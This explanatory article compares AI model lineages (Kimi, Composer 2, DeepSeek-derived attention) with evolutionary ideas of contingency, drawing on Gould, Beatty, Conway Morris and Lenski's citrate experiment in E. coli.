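# Historical contingency and founder effects in AI model lineages

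## AI model lineages and what it means for one to persist

An AI model lineage is a line of models in which later ones inherit something from earlier ones, whether trained weights, a design, or the data and working habits of the company that built them. Biologists have long asked how much of what survives today goes back to early accidents, and the same question arises for AI because only a few companies build the strongest models. In AI, the accidents include which company raised money in a given year and which design its engineers happened to pick. Biologists call the dependence of later outcomes on such earlier events historical contingency. A founder effect is a narrower idea, a lasting bias in a population that arises because the few individuals that started it were not a representative sample.

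### Models, weights and training

Most of the models discussed here are large language models, which produce text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. A model's *weights*, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts to improve the model's output. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them. The *architecture* is the structure the weights fit into, including how many layers of calculation the model has, what each layer does and how the layers connect. Two models can share an architecture and have no weights in common, because a training run from scratch starts with random numbers and each run ends with different weights.

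A *base model* is the product of pretraining, the stage in which a developer trains a new network on an enormous body of text. Pretraining is expensive, so most people who want a model for a particular job start from somebody else's base model and fine-tune it. *Fine-tuning* takes weights that already exist and trains them further on a smaller set of examples. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, write the operation down exactly. Let θ stand for the existing weights and D for a set of pairs, each with an input x and a desired output y. Fine-tuning starts at θ and adjusts the weights to minimise

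−Σ log p_θ(y | x), summed over the pairs in D,

which amounts to making the desired outputs more probable. The weights at the start belong to the parent, the weights at the end to the child. Developers often add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Post-training is the usual name for everything that comes after pretraining.

*Distillation* means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student learns to give the sort of answers the teacher gives but receives none of its weights, and it may have a different architecture and owner.

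All of this is easier when developers publish their weights. In *Open-weight models*, the research group Epoch AI calls a model open-weight when its core parameters are public, which lets anyone download, run and build on it. Customers can use a closed model only through its developer's own apps and services.

### Mutation, selection and fitness

In biology, a *mutation* is a change in hereditary material, often an error in copying DNA. A mutation is no more likely to occur because it would help the organism. *Selection* occurs when a variant becomes more common because it causes its carriers to leave more offspring than carriers of another variant. A variant's *fitness* is roughly the expected number of offspring per carrier in a given environment, and it may be high in one environment but low in another.

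Evolutionary terms fit AI models only loosely, because engineers choose most changes to a model expecting them to improve it. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces family trees among 1.86 million models on the sharing platform Hugging Face. It still uses the term "mutation", but it finds that the changes are fast and directed.

Natural selection has a closer counterpart in developers' choice of base models. Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, built its coding agent Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the engineers compared models on how well they predicted Cursor's own code, their programming knowledge, their ability to track a program's state and how efficiently they would run. Cursor chose K2.5 for its coding ability and efficiency, but Composer 2 started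 with everything else in K2.5's weights too, including properties that played no part in the decision. A model's fitness would then mean something like its expected number of descendants, which presumably depends on its licence, price and release date as much as on its quality.

### Three kinds of descent

In descent *through weights*, the most literal kind, the child starts as a copy of the parent's weights, which further training then changes. Ogawa and colleagues call the resulting structure a model tree, in which a pretrained model is the root and every other model has exactly one parent. Developers sometimes merge the weights of two or more models, and the merged model does not fit a tree because it has several parents. Descent *through architecture* passes on the design but not the weights, as when engineers build a model from a published design and train it from scratch. Descent *through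 a developer* links one company's successive models, which share staff, data and training recipes even when the newest has fresh weights and a new design.

A lineage traced through weights can cross from one company to another. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Moonshot made Kimi K2.5 by training an earlier model, Kimi K2-Base, on a further 15 trillion tokens of text and other media. Cursor, a different company, then made Composer 2 by training K2.5 further on a mix of data that was mostly code, followed by reinforcement learning on coding tasks.

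Kimi K3 is very probably the root of a new tree rather than part of this one. K2.5 has 1.04 trillion weights, while K3 has 2.8 trillion in what Moonshot AI's model documentation, *Kimi K3*, presents as a new architecture, so K2.5's weights could not simply be copied into it. In October 2026, Moonshot announced K3's child, K3.1 Pro, which its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as "a post-trained version of Kimi K3".

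Tracing K3's lineage by architecture gives a different family. The machine-learning writer Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, calls K3 essentially a scaled-up version of Kimi Linear, a 48-billion-parameter model that Moonshot released the year before. K3 inherited Kimi Linear's form of attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it produces the next one. K3 also has 896 sub-networks called "experts", of which only 16 work on any given token. Raschka identifies their compressed design as essentially the one in Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra.

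K3.1 Pro has one parent by weights, K3, but two by architecture. Moonshot kept the attention mechanism in 69 of K3's 93 layers and replaced it in the other 24 with a version of DeepSeek Sparse Attention, a design from a rival Chinese company. Each of those 24 layers attends to all the preceding text in K3, but in K3.1 Pro a small trained component, the indexer, selects at most 2,048 token positions for the layer to attend to at each step. The Korean model A.X K2 also uses DeepSeek's design. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) credits DeepSeek for the model's indexer, which likewise selects at most 2,048 positions, or 1.6 percent of a context of 128,000 tokens.

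If lineage is traced by developer, the Kimi family runs from K2 through K2.5, K2.6 and K2.7 Code to K3 and K3.1 Pro. It excludes Composer 2, which Cursor counts as the third member of its own series, after Composer and Composer 1.5.

| Model | Parent through weights | Parent through architecture | Predecessor at the same developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 1.5 |
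| Kimi K3 | None known | Kimi Linear, with an expert design shared with Nemotron 3 Ultra | The Kimi K2 series |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3, with DeepSeek's sparse attention | Kimi K3 |

Outsiders can check some of these relationships for themselves. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, compared more than 110 pairs of open-weight models using nothing but the weights. A model stores its weights in large tables, or matrices, several to a layer. For each matrix W they computed

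t(W) = √tr(WᵀW) = √(Σ σᵢ²),

where the σᵢ are the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches its inputs in different directions. Listing t layer by layer gives a profile of the model, and the correlation between two profiles gives a similarity score. Models with a common base scored highest and independently trained models lowest. In between came models of different sizes from one release, such as the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Such siblings share an architecture and a training pipeline, and apparently that is enough to leave a mark on the numbers. Whether successive generations from one developer carry a similar mark is a separate matter, which Chen and colleagues did not test.

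A similarity score between two models does not show which is the parent and which is the child. Ogawa and colleagues tried to infer this from the probabilities that models assign to given texts, reasoning that a child keeps its parent's improved fit to the parent's training examples. They built 25 small model trees with known parentage, and their method identified the right parent 74 percent of the time when given the actual fine-tuning examples. Guessing would have been right at most about 17 percent of the time.

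Closed models are much harder to trace because their developers don't release the weights or training data. For Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini, the developer's own succession of models is usually the only lineage outsiders can trace.

### Persistence

A lineage persists if it still has descendants in use. A trait is any property that can be compared between models, such as an architecture, a habit of speech or a tendency to cheat, and it persists if those descendants keep it. Whether a lineage has persisted can depend on the kind of descent, such as shared weights or a shared developer. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* reported that Cursor was training its next model from scratch, without the open-source base of earlier Composer models. Once such a model replaces Composer 2, the developer's line continues, but that part of Cursor's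 business no longer uses the Kimi weights.

Developer lines can also merge. Cursor (2026) announced that SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, had completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026. Cursor presented the new Grok 4.6 as an early look at what the two could build together. A later Grok model might therefore use some of Composer's training recipe without inheriting any of its weights.

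### How few lineages lead

Only a few developers build models at the frontier of AI (the strongest models at a given time). As of December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead it. In a review of 2025, the newsletter Interconnects counted four substantive providers of closed models and far more providers of open-weight models, though adoption of open-weight models was heavily concentrated on a few.

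The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, expected K3.1 Pro to rank first among them, ahead of models from Xiaomi and DeepSeek, once its weights were released. The release followed on November 4. K3.1 Pro had also caught up with most of the closed models on a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gave its score as 55, behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, both at 53.

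That is weak evidence for a fourth leader. Franzen cited the same score but ranked K3.1 Pro fourth overall, while Willison ranked it second. In Moonshot's own comparison, K3.1 Pro scored 25 points below Opus 5.5 and 30 below GPT-6 Astra on a test of scientific computing. Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models since. Epoch AI found that open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026 on an index that combines many benchmarks.

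The number of leading lineages depends on whether descent is traced through weights, developers, or architecture. There may be more lineages by weights than by developer, because a company can start a new one with every pretraining run, but outsiders cannot count those runs at closed developers. There are fewer by architecture, since nearly all large language models are variants of the transformer. By any of these counts, there are so few lineages that the failure of a single company at the wrong moment could have removed a large share of them.

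### Three separate questions

People discussing early accidents in AI often conflate three questions: which lineages survive, which traits survive with them, and whether the same traits would have appeared if history had been rerun.

A lineage's survival depends largely on money, users, timing and which base models companies like Cursor choose. Even a full account of why a lineage survived would not explain which of its traits did, because lineages and traits can survive without each other. Moonshot's lineage continued with K3, for example, but Raschka points out that K3 no longer has rotary position embeddings, a common way of encoding each token's position in a text. And if DeepSeek closed tomorrow, K3.1 Pro and A.X K2 would still use its sparse attention.

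It is harder to say what another run of history would have produced, since nobody can observe one. A trait that all the surviving models share may be the only workable solution to some problem, or one of several that everybody copied from whoever got there first. Both could be partly true of the residual path, the connection that carries information past each layer of a model. DeepSeek and Moonshot each set out to improve it. DeepSeek widened the path in V4. Moonshot's K3 links layers across the depth of the model and weights each link by an attention score, which by Raschka's account adds about 4 percent to the cost of training and 2 percent to the cost of running the model. If only one of these companies had existed, some improvement would probably have turned up anyway, though perhaps not both versions. DeepSeek's version has since appeared in another developer's model, GLM-5.3-Flash,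 and someone who saw only the models descended from that one might easily take that version for the natural way to build a residual path.

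## Gould's replayed tape and the two meanings of contingency

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould thought people make this kind of mistake about animals. They see only the body plans that survived and assume those plans had to survive. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), he argued that others could easily have survived instead.

His evidence came from the Burgess Shale, a bed of fossils in British Columbia about 530 million years old that preserves even soft-bodied animals. Charles Walcott, who found it in 1909, interpreted the fossils in line with traditional ideas of progress. From the 1970s, Harry Whittington and two of his former students, Derek Briggs and Simon Conway Morris, re-examined the fossils and described animals unlike anything alive today. *Opabinia*, for instance, had five eyes and a nozzle at the front.

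### From strange fossils to a replayed tape

Gould's argument starts from the variety of the Burgess animals. He distinguished *diversity*, the number of species, from *disparity*, the range of anatomical designs. Three species of mouse are as diverse as an elephant, a tree and an ant, but far less disparate. Gould held that the number of species has grown since then, while the number of designs has fallen. Nearly 80 percent of the animal species that biologists have described are arthropods, mostly insects.

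Most of the early designs must therefore have died out, and Gould put a major Burgess lineage's chance of extinction at about 90 percent. Losses on that scale could also result from a fair contest that the better-built designs won, so the argument needs the further premise that survival resembled a lottery. Gould took this premise seriously because a mass extinction can change conditions so abruptly that a group's usual strengths stop mattering. Fish that swim well still die when their pond dries up, but a lungfish may survive because of a feature that evolved long before for some other use.

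If survival was a lottery, another draw would have produced another animal kingdom. Gould imagined a hundred designs of which ten survive. The number of possible sets of survivors is

100! / (10! × 90!) ≈ 17 trillion,

so the same ten would almost never come up twice. This number matters less for human origins than it seems to. In a fair lottery of this kind any single design survives in a tenth of the draws, and humans needed only one of them, the chordates, the group to which all vertebrates belong. *Pikaia*, the first known chordate, would thus have had a one-in-ten chance. Human prospects become tiny on Gould's account because the path from there to here ran through thousands of further improbable stages. Six one-in-ten draws in a row already bring the chance down to one in a million.

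Gould imagined going back to the Burgess seas, erasing everything that has happened since, and letting history run again. He called this thought experiment "replaying life's tape". He expected every replay to take a radically different course, with a vanishingly small chance of producing anything like human intelligence. In his view, each step would still have a cause, and a historian could explain any replay afterwards, though nobody could have predicted it at the start.

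The weakest premise is that survival was a lottery, unrelated to fitness. In *Evolutionary Contingency as Non-Trivial Objective Probability*, Wong points out that Gould never explicitly justifies this assumption. Gould granted that some groups may have had an edge, but said that nobody knows how to identify them. Wong also mentions claims that newer fossils and better ways of measuring anatomy show less disparity in this period than Gould believed.

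### An identical start or a small change

In one passage, Gould restarts the tape "from an identical starting point". In another, he writes that if you "alter any early event, ever so slightly", evolution takes a different channel. In *Replaying Life's Tape* (2006), the philosopher John Beatty showed that these are different experiments, each giving contingency a different meaning.

In the *unpredictability sense*, an outcome is contingent if the same starting point can lead to different outcomes. Beatty imagines indistinguishable organisms in indistinguishable environments. They may still evolve differently, because they undergo different mutations or the same mutations in a different order.

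In the *dependence sense*, an outcome is contingent if changing an earlier event would have changed it. Beatty's example of an outcome that isn't contingent in this sense is the position of a marble at the bottom of a bowl. The marble would have rolled to the same spot from anywhere inside the rim, so its position doesn't show where it started. By contrast, whales have no legs, like fish, but natural selection has not completely removed the pelvises they inherited from four-legged ancestors.

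Beatty also combines the two senses, calling an outcome contingent when the earlier states were necessary for it, or very nearly so, but not sufficient.

Showing that an outcome depended on an earlier event does not show that things could well have turned out otherwise, because the earlier event may itself have been hard to avoid. Wong illustrates this with trains from London. If every track to Paris runs through Lille, then reaching Paris depends on passing through Lille. Yet if the trains are reliable and the station signs are clear, a passenger for Paris will almost certainly get there. Wong takes the point from the philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem, who distinguishes causal necessity from historical inevitability.

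In a later essay, also called *Replaying Life's Tape*, Beatty argues that Gould meant a replay from an identical start. If an experimenter rewinds the tape and removes *Pikaia*, the rerun may show how much depended on *Pikaia*, but not whether it survived by luck, because the experimenter has decided its fate. A replay that begins before the extinctions leaves *Pikaia*'s survival to chance. Gould's description of his "key experiment" supports this reading, since the experiment begins with all the Burgess animals still alive.

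Whether two starting points count as identical depends on how much detail the description includes. For example, two training runs of an AI model may share a recipe and differ only in their initial random numbers. They count as one starting point with two outcomes if the description covers only the recipe, but as two starting points if it also includes the random numbers.

### Which accidents count

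Beatty looked for the accidents mainly in mutation. Another philosopher, Derek Turner, replied that Gould meant the random sorting of whole species, in which some persist and others vanish for reasons unrelated to how well they suit their environment. Gould's biography gives Turner's reading some support. Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, notes that in the 1970s Gould belonged to a group of researchers who reproduced patterns in the fossil record with purely random models. Gould often credited that work with shaping his later ideas. But Blount finds Gould inconsistent about whether contingency includes randomness.

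If Turner is right, experiments on evolving bacteria can't settle Gould's claim, because they contain nothing like the loss of whole branches from the tree of life.

McConwell and Currie, in *Gouldian Arguments & the Sources of Contingency*, suspect that Beatty and Turner may simply be interested in different scales. They argue that it matters which process causes contingency. Gould wanted to show that natural selection within populations is not enough to explain the large-scale history of life. Contingency alone does not establish this, because selection can itself produce contingent outcomes.

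Their example is the three-colour vision of humans and some other primates. One hypothesis is that it spread because it helped their ancestors find ripe fruit. If so, its spread depended on the trait being heritable and on those ancestors having already moved into a habitat with fruit. The outcome would have been different if either condition had not held, but the ordinary theory of selection covers both. Gould's conclusion requires a source of contingency outside that theory, such as extinctions that strike species regardless of how well adapted they are.

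A similar distinction is useful for AI. When a company fails because a funding round collapsed, all its models lose their developer regardless of quality, which resembles Turner's sorting of species. An engineer's arbitrary choice between two designs is more like a mutation. Evidence that one kind of accident mattered would not show whether the other did.

### How contingent is an outcome?

Contingency comes in degrees, an idea that the microbiologist Blount developed from work by Ben-Menahem and the philosopher Eric Desjardins. In Blount's account, a process is contingent only if more than one outcome is possible from the same starting state and the outcome depends on at least some of the events that lead to it. Blount calls a sequence of such events a causal chain, or more simply a path. Several paths may lead to the same outcome, but each path must lead to only one. The paths must also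 stay at least partly separate, because if every path connected with every other, the route taken would not matter.

The last requirement is that something the starting state did not determine must intervene along the way. Blount illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Lamprecht. A hunter who is an excellent shot fires at a deer, but a breeze has moved a twig into the line of fire. The twig deflects the bullet, and the deer runs off unharmed. The breeze had no causal connection with the hunter's plan or the deer's movements until the bullet hit the twig.

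How contingent the process is then depends on how many outcomes are possible, how many paths lead to each and how likely each path is. Blount gives the example of a process with 500 paths and 20 possible outcomes, in which 481 paths lead to one outcome, A, and one path leads to each of the other 19. If all the paths are equally likely, A occurs with probability 481/500, or about 96 percent. If each outcome had 25 paths instead, A would occur only 5 percent of the time.

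Counting paths can mislead, because some may be much more likely than others. The probability of an outcome O is

P(O) = Σ pᵢ, summed over the paths i that end in O,

where pᵢ is the probability of path i. Suppose that the single path to another outcome, B, has a probability of 90 percent, and that the remaining 499 paths share the other 10 percent equally. Outcome A still has 481 of the 500 paths, but its probability is now 481 × 0.1/499, or less than 10 percent.

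If a replay is independent of the first run, the probability that both end in the same outcome is the sum of P(O)² over all outcomes.

| Arrangement of the 500 paths | Probability of A | Probability that two runs end alike |
|---|---|---|
| 25 to each outcome, all equally likely | 5% | 5% |
| 481 to A, all equally likely | 96% | 93% |
| 481 to A, but the one path to B has probability 90% | 10% | 82% |

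A highly repeatable process can still occasionally produce a very contingent result. In Blount's example with equally likely paths, most runs end in A whatever happens along the way. But only one path leads to each of the other 19 outcomes, so when a run ends in one of them, a change at almost any step could have prevented it.

Blount adds that it matters how much the outcomes differ. If the 20 outcomes are nearly the same, it makes little difference which one occurs, even if the paths are spread evenly among them. The results also depend on where the replay starts. An early accident may close off so many paths that every replay from a later point ends the same way, making the outcome look inevitable even though it depended on the accident. Similarly, in Blount's bacteria, an ability that never appeared in reruns from the original strain evolved repeatedly in reruns from later in one population's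 history.

### Conway Morris and the case from convergence

Simon Conway Morris, whose work on the Burgess fossils Gould had praised, was one of Gould's main opponents. Beatty quotes a 1985 paper in which Conway Morris imagined turning back the clock and thought that the wiwaxids, a group of Burgess animals, might then have succeeded in place of the molluscs. But Conway Morris (2010), in *Evolution*, argues that evolution is predictable and repeats an earlier claim that something very like a human is "an evolutionary inevitability".

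His case rests on *convergence*, the independent evolution of the same trait in separate lineages. Flight evolved at least twice, and perhaps four times, among the theropods, the group of dinosaurs from which birds descend. Madagascar's poisonous frogs closely resemble the poison-arrow frogs of the American tropics. A single-celled parasite that lives in a worm's gut has evolved the attachment structures and segmented body of a tapeworm. The proteins insects use to detect smells have the same seven-part structure as the light-sensing proteins in their eyes, but the two kinds evolved separately.

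Conway Morris infers from many such cases that only a few solutions work, so accidents may affect the route a lineage takes but seldom where it ends up. On this view, evolution behaves like Beatty's marble. He also argues that big innovations are less improbable than they look, because their components often exist already. Sponges, for instance, have no nerves but do have many of the proteins that other animals use to receive signals between nerve cells.

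He accepts that Blount's bacteria acquired the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen through a historical accident. But he considers the accident "of only parochial relevance", because the vast majority of other microbes can already use citrate. He and Blount can agree about what happened in the flask, but they disagree about whether the outcome that matters is this population's new ability or whether citrate-eaters exist somewhere in nature.

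A long list of convergences does not show how common convergence is. Blount objects that Conway Morris collected striking cases informally, without systematically counting the traits that evolved only once. Blount describes a more careful survey by Geerat Vermeij, who examined 78 major innovations and found that 55 had evolved more than once. The other 23, which were much older on average, seemed to have evolved only once. Vermeij suggested that some of these may also have had several origins, with the evidence since lost. Blount thinks Vermeij too readily treated lineages as independent.

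Independence is crucial because related lineages may evolve in the same way due to what they inherited. Many biologists therefore distinguish convergence from parallelism. *Convergent and parallel evolution in life habit of the scallops* defines convergence as lineages with different ancestral forms evolving the same form. In parallelism, the lineages start from similar forms. Repeated outcomes among close relatives could then reflect history's influence, because an early event gave them all the same starting materials.

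McConwell and Currie offer colour vision as an example. The quokka, a small Australian marsupial, evolved three-colour vision separately from humans. It eats grass, shrubs and leaves, and nothing suggests that its ancestors lived on fruit, so the two lineages probably did not face the same problem. But they did inherit similar developmental machinery from a common mammalian ancestor. Cuttlefish have eyes much like those of vertebrates and communicate with complex visual signals, but they appear to be colour-blind. McConwell and Currie suggest that colour vision would have helped cuttlefish but that, given their history, they lacked the means to evolve it.

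The example is only suggestive, because some of the marsupials seem to make their third pigment with a different gene from the one primates use, and McConwell and Currie acknowledge that a single trait may not be representative. Ord and Summers (2015), in *Repeated evolution and the impact of evolutionary history on adaptation*, looked for a broader pattern by combining published reports of repeated evolution. They found far more cases among close relatives than among distant ones. The pattern was strong for body form but not for behaviour and physiology, where similar traits often appeared in distant relatives too. Some traits may therefore depend much more than others on inherited starting materials.

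### Testing a claim that something was an accident

The claim "it was an accident" is too vague to test until someone specifies the outcome and the alternatives. Wong proposes a definition that includes both. An outcome O is contingent to degree P within a range R of scenarios, where P is the objective probability, strictly between 0 and 1, that O evolves in that range. A reader can then ask which outcome a claim is about, how finely the claim describes that outcome, and what the outcome is supposed to be contingent on.

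Blount recounts an incident from the American Civil War that shows how much it matters how an outcome is described. In November 1861, General Ulysses S. Grant got up from a sofa on a riverboat shortly before a musket ball struck the place where his head had been. If he had stayed there and died, he could not have been elected president in 1868. It is less clear whether Abraham Lincoln's re-election in 1864 also depended on Grant's survival. Grant had put General Sherman in command of the army that captured Atlanta, which helped Lincoln win, but without Grant, Lincoln might still have won some other way. So the way Lincoln won depended on Grant leaving the sofa, but the fact that he won may not have.

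The same questions help clarify where Gould and Conway Morris disagree. We would hardly expect a replay from the Burgess seas to produce *Homo sapiens* with exactly our anatomy. Gould went further and doubted that anything resembling human intelligence would return, and he and Conway Morris contradict each other on that broader outcome. A replay from the first primates would be a different test, because most of the improbable stages would already have happened.

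Whether Kimi K3.1 Pro has its sparse attention by accident depends partly on how specifically the outcome is described. Many paths probably lead to some method of reducing the work of attending to long texts, because every developer has a reason to want one, but far fewer lead to DeepSeek's particular method. A claim that K3.1 Pro has DeepSeek's method by accident also has to name the accident. K3.1 Pro could not have adopted the method from DeepSeek if DeepSeek had never developed it. But calling the result unpredictable also requires evidence that DeepSeek might easily have failed to develop the method, or that Moonshot's engineers might easily have chosen something else.

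## The citrate experiment and other reruns of evolution

Rerunning a process can show whether it could easily have turned out differently. Biologists can rerun evolution with bacteria because many bacteria survive freezing and grow again when thawed. The best-known experiment of this kind began in 1988, when biologist Richard Lenski founded twelve populations from a single strain of *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium.

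### Twelve flasks

The populations started out identical except for a harmless marker that distinguishes six of them from the other six. Each lives in its own flask, in a liquid medium with a little glucose. Every day, researchers move 1 percent of each population into fresh medium, where the bacteria multiply until the glucose runs out. This hundredfold growth takes log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 generations, since the population doubles with each one. Researchers also freeze a sample of each population every 500 generations and can restart a population from any of these samples, much as an AI developer can resume training from a saved copy of a partly trained model.

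The bacteria never exchange genes, and nothing is supposed to enter the flasks from outside. The populations can therefore diverge only through mutation, selection and *genetic drift*, meaning chance changes in how common a variant is. Because all twelve populations started the same way and were kept under the same conditions, the experiment tests contingency in the sense of unpredictability.

For a long time the experiment produced little sign of contingency. Blount lists many changes that happened in all twelve populations. They all became much better at growing in the medium, improving quickly at first and more slowly later. Their cells grew larger, and they lost the ability to feed on ribose, another sugar. At least three genes changed in every population, although most genes had not changed in any. But repetition is to be expected in such a simple environment. The medium offered one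 main niche, and Lenski had kept the glucose low partly to prevent more complicated arrangements from evolving.

### A leftover ingredient

The medium also contained about twelve times as many molecules of citrate as of glucose. *E. coli* can break citrate down inside the cell, but it cannot take citrate in as food when oxygen is present. This trait is so consistent that microbiologists use it to help identify the species.

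Blount traced how citrate got into the medium. In the 1940s, Bernard Davis developed the original medium to isolate mutants that could not grow without some added nutrient. He treated the cultures with penicillin, which kills only dividing cells and so spares such mutants. A little citrate made the penicillin kill faster, and by 1950 citrate was a standard ingredient. Other laboratories then adopted the medium for experiments unrelated to penicillin, and nobody revised the recipe. Researchers later discovered that citrate also helps *E. coli* absorb iron, but the medium contains far more citrate than that requires. Blount attributes the excess to "historical accident and conservative lab practice".

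The result therefore depended on an accident that happened decades before the experiment began. If the recipe for the growth medium had lost its citrate before 1988, none of the twelve populations could have evolved to live on citrate.

### The cloudy flask

On 25 January 2003, Tim Cooper of Lenski's laboratory noticed that one flask was much cloudier than the others. Every earlier case had turned out to be contamination, so the laboratory discarded the population and restarted it from the sample from generation 33,000. Within three weeks, the new flask was cloudy too. Tests showed that its bacteria were *E. coli*, carried mutations distinctive of this population, and could live on citrate.

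Blount dated the ability to use citrate by testing 1,280 colonies grown from the frozen samples. None of those from generation 31,000 or earlier had it, but about 0.5 percent of the population did at generation 31,500. That share rose to 15 and then 19 percent before falling to about 1 percent at generation 33,000. The early citrate users grew so poorly on citrate that rivals with a new advantage, probably in competing for glucose, were apparently pushing them out. Then the citrate users became much better at using citrate, and the population grew several-fold. Some of the other bacteria survived because they were still better at competing for glucose.

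Each population had by then gone through billions of mutations, enough for every ordinary single-letter change in its DNA to have occurred many times. Yet only one population had evolved the ability to use citrate, and it had done so late. The ability might have required one extremely rare mutation that could have happened at any time. Or it might have required a mutation that could occur, or take effect, only after certain earlier ones. The second possibility is called *potentiation*, in which earlier changes make a later innovation possible without producing it.

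### Replays from frozen samples

A replay can distinguish these explanations. If the ability needed only a rare mutation, bacteria from any generation should be equally likely to evolve it. If it also needed an earlier potentiating change, bacteria from after that change should evolve it more often. Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski tested this in three series of replays, starting from bacteria that could not yet use citrate.

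| Series | Form of each replay | Replays | Citrate use evolved in | Generations the successful founders came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A population transferred daily for about 3,700 generations | 72 | 4 | 30,500; 31,500; 32,500 (twice) |
| Second | A plate with citrate as the only food, kept for 59 days | 340 | 5 | 32,000 (four times); 32,500 |
| Third | The same, with more cells per plate, kept for 45 days | 2,800 | 8 | 20,000 (twice); 27,000 (twice); 31,000; 31,500; 32,000 (twice) |

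The ability came back 17 times, but never in bacteria from before generation 20,000. That alone is not overwhelming evidence, because only 852 of the 3,212 replays began that early. If the founder's generation made no difference and each recurrence was independent, the chance that all 17 would come from generation 20,000 or later would be

(60/72)⁴ × (300/340)⁵ × (2,000/2,800)⁸ ≈ 0.017,

where each fraction is the share of a series that started at generation 20,000 or later.

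Most of the successful founders came from late generations, which also strengthens the case for potentiation. Thirteen of the 17 recurrences came from founders from generation 30,500 or later. Blount compared the average generation of the successful founders with the average expected from random shuffling. For all three series together, the probability of so large a difference by chance was below 0.0001. The largest series provided the weakest evidence on its own, with a probability of about 0.08, mainly because one founder from generation 20,000 produced citrate users twice.

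Blount's team then tried to measure the size of the effect. If a fraction P₀ of cultures produces no mutants and each culture contains N cells, the mutation rate is

μ = −ln(P₀)/N.

Seven strains that had already produced citrate users in a replay were tested in another 280 cultures of about 11 billion cells each. Two of the cultures produced citrate users, a rate of about 6.6 × 10⁻¹³ per cell per generation, though an estimate based on two successes is rough. The founding strain produced none, and its rate was probably no higher than 3.6 × 10⁻¹³. Potentiation had made citrate use more likely to evolve, but it was still very unlikely, since even the higher rate is hundreds of times lower than the usual rate of change at a single DNA letter.

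To rule out a higher general mutation rate in the potentiated strains, Blount measured how often they regained the ability to use arabinose, an unrelated sugar. Their rate was within 1 percent of the founding strain's.

### From a weak ability to a strong one

Biologists divide the evolution of citrate use into three stages, namely potentiation, *actualization* (the first appearance of the ability) and *refinement* (its later improvement).

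The actualizing mutation gave a copy of an existing gene a new promoter, the piece of DNA that controls when a gene is active. The gene, *citT*, codes for a protein that carries citrate into the cell, and *E. coli* normally uses it only without oxygen. In this population, a stretch of DNA containing *citT* was copied, and the copy landed behind the promoter of a neighbouring gene. That promoter works in the presence of oxygen, so the cell could now take in citrate under the conditions in the flask.

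The new ability was weak because the CitT protein brings in each citrate molecule in exchange for a smaller molecule, such as succinate, that the cell could otherwise have used. A refining mutation switched on a second gene, *dctA*, whose protein brings the succinate back into the cell, where it can be exchanged for more citrate.

Potentiation has been harder to explain. *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation* (Quandt, Gollihar et al., 2015) traced part of it to *gltA*, the gene for an enzyme that helps cells process acetate. Bacteria growing on glucose release acetate as waste and feed on it once the glucose is gone. A mutation in *gltA* improved growth on acetate and happened to help the first weak citrate users survive. But once their descendants could use citrate efficiently, the same mutation slowed their growth. New *gltA* mutations that reduced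 the enzyme's activity below its original level then spread.

Quandt and colleagues also report that the founding strain can make full use of citrate when researchers give it only the *citT* and *dctA* changes. None of the other mutations from the preceding 30,000 generations is strictly necessary for the finished ability. This changes the meaning of potentiation, because the difficulty must have lain in getting from the first change to the second.

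### Why the first step failed for so long

Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, measured how beneficial the first step would have been at different times. They inserted an active copy of *citT* into strains from throughout the population's history. Each altered strain then competed for three days against a version without the active gene.

In the founding strain, the active gene raised fitness by about 1 percent, which is close to the smallest difference the method can detect, so the evidence for a benefit there is fairly weak. In the strain in which citrate use had evolved, the benefit was a little over 2 percent. Leon and colleagues also tested 23 other strains from later than the founder. The gene was harmful in 11 of them, and in five of those it cut fitness by more than 20 percent. The team examined two of the five more closely, and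 both took much longer to start growing after a transfer.

The value of the first step therefore did not rise steadily as the population prepared for it. Along the line that led to citrate use, Leon and colleagues estimate that it changed roughly as follows:

| Generations | Effect of the first step on fitness |
|---|---|
| The founder and early strains | +1.7% |
| About 10,000 to 20,000 | −5.4% |
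| 25,000 to 27,000 | Close to zero |
| 29,000 onwards | +2.4% |

In the middle period, selection would have removed any new citrate user before it could acquire the second mutation. In the early period, the first step was probably slightly useful, but Leon and colleagues argue that citrate use still failed because other mutations were far more useful at the time.

Fitness in these experiments is a ratio of growth rates, so a strain with a 1 percent advantage completes 101 doublings while an ordinary strain completes 100. A rival with a 10 percent advantage completes 110 in the same time. If the two strains began in equal numbers, the rival ends up 2⁹, or 512, times as common as the first. Early in the experiment, many mutations gave a large advantage on glucose. By generation 29,000 the population had used up most of them, and a 2 percent improvement was among the best still available, so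 weak citrate users could finally last long enough to improve.

On this account, the innovation depended on two kinds of history. The lineage needed a genetic background in which the first step was useful, and competition in the flask had to slow down. Competition slowed in all twelve populations, so the slowdown cannot explain why only one evolved citrate use, but the genetic background may. All twelve acquired mutations in a gene called *nadR*, which Leon and colleagues suspect made the first step harmful, and the other eleven may never have overcome this effect.

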